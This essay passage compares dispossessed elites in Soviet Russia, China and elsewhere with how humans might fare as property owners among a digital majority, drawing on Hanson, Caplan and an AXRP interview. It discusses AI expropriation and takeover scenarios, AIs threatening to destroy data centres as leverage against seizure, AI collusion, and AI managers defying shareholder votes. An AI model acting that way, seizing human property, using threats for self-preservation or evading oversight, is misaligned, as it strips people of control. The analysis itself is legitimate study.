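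Some families saved wealth by hiding or moving it. From 1931 to 1936, Soviet shops called Torgsin sold food for gold and silver, so a hidden bracelet could keep a family alive during a famine, though it seldom restored a fortune. Shanghai's cotton manufacturers did much better because, unlike landlords, they could move much of their capital. As the Communists advanced in the late 1940s, several of them sent money and machinery to Hong Kong, where they built one of the colony's main industries.

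Restitution usually required a change of regime or policy. In 1825, France's restored monarchy granted annuities with a face value of about a billion francs to nobles whose land revolutionary governments had sold. China returned some houses and bank deposits to former capitalists from the late 1970s. One of them, Rong Yiren, founded the state investment company CITIC in 1979 and later became the country's vice-president. The government wanted his experience and his contacts abroad, so the effects of restitution and of his usefulness are hard to separate. Post-communist Russia did not return land or factories to the heirs of their 1917 owners, and the Junkers' heirs got only partial compensation.

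### Who is missing from the figures

A survey of grandchildren leaves out people whom the state killed before they had children. Suppose a revolution destroys or exiles 30 of 100 elite families, and the descendants of the other 70 earn 16 per cent more than average. A survey within the country will show a 16 per cent advantage, but if the 30 lost families count as zero, the original 100 together have only 81 per cent of the income of 100 average families. The survivors may also have been the most adaptable families, or the least conspicuous.

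Lankina and Libman chose to study the meshchane partly because members of this estate, such as a cobbler with a market stall, could escape notice more easily than nobles or merchants. Nobles and merchants were better educated or richer, but the Bolsheviks persecuted nobles with particular severity, and many merchants had well-known names. The record of the meshchane is therefore weaker evidence of what happened to great landowners, although Lankina argues in her book that nobles and clergy also adapted to Soviet life.

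Leaving out exiles can bias the results in the opposite direction. A family that moved its mills from Shanghai to Hong Kong may have recovered far better than one that stayed, but a survey of mainland China will not include it. Deaths among other groups also affect the comparison. Lankina notes that the peasants Stalin deported as kulaks were often the most ambitious in their villages. Without deportation and famine, many of their children might have gone to university, and the old educated families would not have stood out as much.

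Fear also distorted the records. In the 1920s and 1930s, Russians from educated families took factory jobs to acquire a working-class background, and children of Muslim clergy got certificates saying they were peasants. Lankina's own family kept only a couple of photographs from before the revolution. When a reviewer suggested comparing the family origins of Soviet medical students with those of French students, she agreed it would be a good test but doubted that honest Soviet data existed. She also accepts that the Soviet Union moved enormous numbers of workers and peasants into better jobs. Her evidence shows that many old families kept an advantage, but not how large a share of the elite they made up.

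### People who had nothing to sell

The recoveries in China and Russia depended on descendants who could do work the new regimes wanted. Even in the South, where connections mattered more, the grandsons' success was largely in better schooling and jobs. None of these studies follows a group that lost its property and also had no prospect of useful work.

Some Russian nobles came close to being economically superfluous. According to memoirs that Lankina and Libman cite, many despised business or had no talent for it, so they gained little when the government allowed private trade in the 1920s. People who had lived on investments and were too old to learn a profession were worse off. The Soviet constitution of 1918 took the vote from anyone living on unearned income, such as interest or rent, and people who lost the vote often also lost their ration cards and housing. They could ask for their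 rights back by showing that they now did "socially useful" work. Those who couldn't work had to sell their remaining belongings or rely on relatives and charity.

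## How far these cases carry over to humans among digital minds

Former rentiers in Soviet Russia could win back the vote by doing useful work. If digital minds outperformed humans at everything, humans might find no useful work to do, so even the harshest historical cases may not match their position. Writers on a digital majority still use this history, sometimes drawing opposite lessons from the same events. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, offers the landed aristocracy as a "historical intuition pump" for how human owners could peacefully lose control. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* uses the same analogy to illustrate a future in which humans and AIs share power and both benefit.

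### How much evidence there is

The history contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all broke up estates within a few years of Japan's defeat and under the same fear of communism, so they are closer to one case than to three. Even ten independent minorities that had all kept their property would prove little. If each had a 26 per cent chance of losing everything, all ten would keep their property about one time in twenty.

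The bias towards famous confiscations could also be large. Suppose majorities dispossessed 20 of 100 wealthy minorities, and historians wrote about 18 of those 20 but only 12 of the other 80. Someone who counted only the minorities in the histories would conclude that 60 per cent were dispossessed, when the true figure was 20 per cent.

Complete destruction can also remove cases from the record. Assadi told AXRP that few sources describe how the Tasmanians lived and that he thinks none of their languages survives. The British settlers could at least record that the Tasmanians existed, but a people whom illiterate neighbours wiped out would probably not appear in any count. Fame and destruction distort the record in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the record is much better evidence of what can happen to a minority than of how often it happens.

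### Digital minds will not grow up to be human

Young workers tolerate the cost of pensions partly because they expect to grow old. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes "ems", software copies of particular human brains that run much faster than the originals. In a passage quoted by his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson concedes that ems, unlike young workers, don't expect to join the group they would be supporting, since they won't become human. But he argues that retired ems will be vulnerable in similar ways. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that an em might work usefully for about a century, as it experiences time, and then have to retire to a slower speed.

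Working ems would therefore want the law to protect retired ems. The law could do that without protecting humans, just as the United States stopped Ephram Nestor's Social Security payments but kept paying other recipients. Assadi also suggested on AXRP that AIs might like to work for a while and then enjoy their wealth, but he had no idea whether they would, and his argument didn't depend on it. His host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that anyone building an AI to work would prefer that it not want to retire.

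Without this expectation, human owners would have to rely more on being needed or on having power. The shared-property view would gain support if AI systems came to own property and newer systems let obsolete ones keep theirs. It would gain more support if the newer systems also let idle humans keep their property.

Filan doubted that relations between human groups were the right comparison. To far more capable minds, humans might be more like animals, whose land people take and whose meat they eat. Assadi replied, following the writer Katja Grace, that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans can.

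Filan then raised the harder case of pigs. If fear of being next restrains the strong, people who expect powerful AI should spare pigs to set a good example, yet most of the people he knows who work on AI risk are not vegetarian. Assadi answered that pigs do not respect anyone else's life either, and that few people have thought about the precedent they are setting, while AIs will know that better AIs are coming. These are real differences, but the behaviour of the people who have thought about the precedent is still weak evidence against the shared-property view.

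### Nowhere to go and nothing to sell

Many of Uganda's Asians could go to Britain, and foreign farmers in Zimbabwe were covered by treaties. If a digital majority controlled the whole world, humans would have no foreign country to flee to or ask for help. If the political-power view is right, this would make them more exposed than almost any minority in the historical record.

Humans might still be able to keep some distance from digital minds. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". Assadi expects many states with different mixtures of humans and AIs. If so, some of them might take in refugees or defend human owners elsewhere. It would be important to watch whether any state did so at real sacrifice to itself, because protection that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of what a state will do in a crisis.

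The elite families who recovered in China and Russia did so largely through skills that the new rulers wanted. Hanson's reasoning suggests that humans would find it hardest to do the same if the digital minds resembled them. Machines that differ greatly from people are likely to leave people some jobs they do better, but an em is a close substitute for a human worker. Assadi hopes that humans could upgrade themselves and keep working. He is not convinced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people modified enough to do so would no longer be recognisably human. If Bostrom is right, humans could keep their economic value only by ceasing to belong to the human minority. If owners are safe only while they are needed, a useful measure is the number of occupations in which a person working with an AI still achieves more than the AI alone.

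### A majority made by copying

Past majorities grew through births and migration, which usually took decades. Hanson assumes that an em economy would double every month. If the em population grew as fast, 1,000 ems would outnumber the world's eight billion or so people in 23 months. Caplan considers such fast growth absurd, citing zoning rules and shortages of materials. He says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

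Ems would also live through far more history in a calendar year. Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so to last ten calendar years, as Zimbabwe's did, a constitutional guarantee would have to survive 10,000 years of em experience. Caplan used this to object to Hanson's hope that humans would be safe. He wrote that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in one human year would be around 40 per cent.

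Caplan's figure requires about 100 generations a year. The table shows how much the result depends on generation length for ems running at 1,000 times human speed.

| Length of an em generation | Generations per human year | Chance of expropriation per human year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% |

The calculation also treats the risk in each generation as independent, although a law that had survived fifty generations might be safer than a new one. In a later reply, Caplan (2016) said his argument made it likely that ems would wipe out humanity within a year, which is a stronger claim than a 40 per cent chance of expropriation implies. But even a risk of 5 per cent a year would add up to about 63 per cent over twenty years. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had called human survival "a reasonable hope", which is different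 from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last a year or two.

Assadi responded to Filan's point that AIs could run copies of themselves on stolen computers by arguing that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so AIs facing expropriation could threaten to blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to take. Humans who still controlled data centres could make a similar threat. Filan expected owners to guard computers better as they became more valuable, and spending on physical security at large data centres would show whether this was happening. Both points concern force, so they matter mainly to the political-power view.

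### Humans would write the first rules

The alarming cases are also imperfect comparisons. Humans are choosing what AI systems learn, whereas no aristocracy chose the values of the factory owners who overtook it. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay that rejects the idea that property rights would survive a sudden AI takeover, thought that AIs might keep following the specification their company had written, in the spirit the company intended.

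Assadi expects the first capable AIs to be easy to align with human wishes. He also expects their values to drift as companies develop new kinds of AI and copy the successful ones, so he wants property law to already protect humans by the time alignment no longer does. He agreed that Filan's worry was plausible: AIs trained to care a great deal about humans would be more likely to hate them than AIs with random values.

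METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the interview, Assadi asked whether Filan would predict that companies would struggle to train a model to hand over its wages willingly once this length reached ten hours. Filan declined and suggested that the difficulty might come at something more like six months. METR's estimates passed ten hours in 2026, but models still have no legal right to wages, so nobody has yet seen whether one would willingly hand them over.

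Humans can also shape the law. Salib and Goldstein say the rights they propose for AIs would not solve every problem, and they also consider legal duties for AIs. The shared-property view supports bringing AIs into the legal system early, and the political-power view would also support writing the rules while humans are still in charge. But humans might write very different laws. In a 2016 post on slavery, Caplan predicted that most people, and therefore the law, would not see ems as human, and that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. Hanson saw no good reason to expect this, since most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong.

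If Caplan is right, humans would resemble Caribbean planters more than pensioners. Assadi thinks individual owners would underestimate the danger, because a revolt threatens everyone, not only the company that provoked it. After Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831, Virginia's legislators debated abolition for this reason but kept slavery. By Assadi's account, one of them compared slaveholding to keeping a tiger farm. A reader of Beren Millidge's essay made the related point that the aristocracy it describes was never a single class with one interest. Humans aren't either, and many would profit from arrangements that weakened human owners as a whole.

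### A small prize, and rivals who might fight over it

Economic growth could make human property hardly worth taking. In the earlier example, where humans owned 5 per cent of all wealth, an added risk of about one chance in 630 a year was enough to deter a seizure. If they owned only 0.1 per cent, about one in 33,000 would be enough. The shared-property view therefore becomes stronger as the human share shrinks.

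But a small share of total wealth can include things that others badly want. Humans might own 0.1 per cent of everything and still occupy most of the Earth's land. Assadi notes that most of the matter humans control is outside their bodies, so an AI that wanted raw materials would gain very little by taking the bodies and much more by taking the rest. Without formally confiscating anything, a majority could also raise taxes on land until humans could not afford to stay. And governments sometimes take small amounts of wealth for political reasons, as Indira Gandhi did with the princes' purses. If the price of land and energy rose much faster than human incomes, the small size of the human share would be little reassurance.

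Digital minds might also distrust one another too much to act together. Some people imagine that AIs would solve this with "treaty bots", which the parties to an agreement would design jointly to enforce it. Assadi points out that one party could hide a flaw that a less capable party might be unable to find. Weaker AIs would then have reason to defend the property rules that also protect humans.

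How far these cases carry over depends on how many kinds of digital mind there are. Most of Hanson's ems (emulated human brains) are copies of the best few hundred humans, and billions of copies of the same few people might find it easier to agree. Rivalry among the powerful doesn't always help the weak, though. It didn't help the Jews of medieval Germany when princes and cities competed for authority over them. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and doesn't rule out AI nationalism. Experiments could test whether AI systems from different developers report one another for stealing or join in, and whether the results differ when all the systems are copies of one.

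### Whether an owning minority is marginal

Caplan objects to calling the humans in Hanson's book marginal. He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalised, however few of them ran companies. He compares the humans to General Motors' main shareholders, whom nobody pities for not assembling cars, and thinks working robots would dominate humans no more than employees dominate shareholders.

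He is right that people can be outnumbered and idle and still have power. Hanson agreed that humans could own most of the em world "for a while" and direct how it spent its spare resources. But when a reader suggested that humans would control the ems from the start, Hanson told him to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies today.

General Motors' shareholders can also rely on courts and police that its employees do not run. If digital minds did nearly all the work, they would presumably be the judges and soldiers too, and human ownership would depend on what they were willing to enforce. *Dos Capital* asks why anyone should expect private property to be respected indefinitely across galaxies when it is not certain to last on Earth. Part of the difficulty, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), is that if an aggressor conquered an occupied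 galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so the threat of punishment would be a weak deterrent.

Caplan's objection is therefore strongest while humans still control enforcement, which fits the political-power view. He evidently sees this weakness, since his 40 per cent estimate assumes that ems could take everything from people who owned nearly all of it. He says the two criticisms are consistent because humans would enjoy the world Hanson describes but probably would not get it. He is still not worried, because he expects people to copy only docile workers, who would pose no serious threat. An early test of human ownership would be whether AI managers carried out a shareholder vote that went against their own interests, and whether a court could force them to if they refused.
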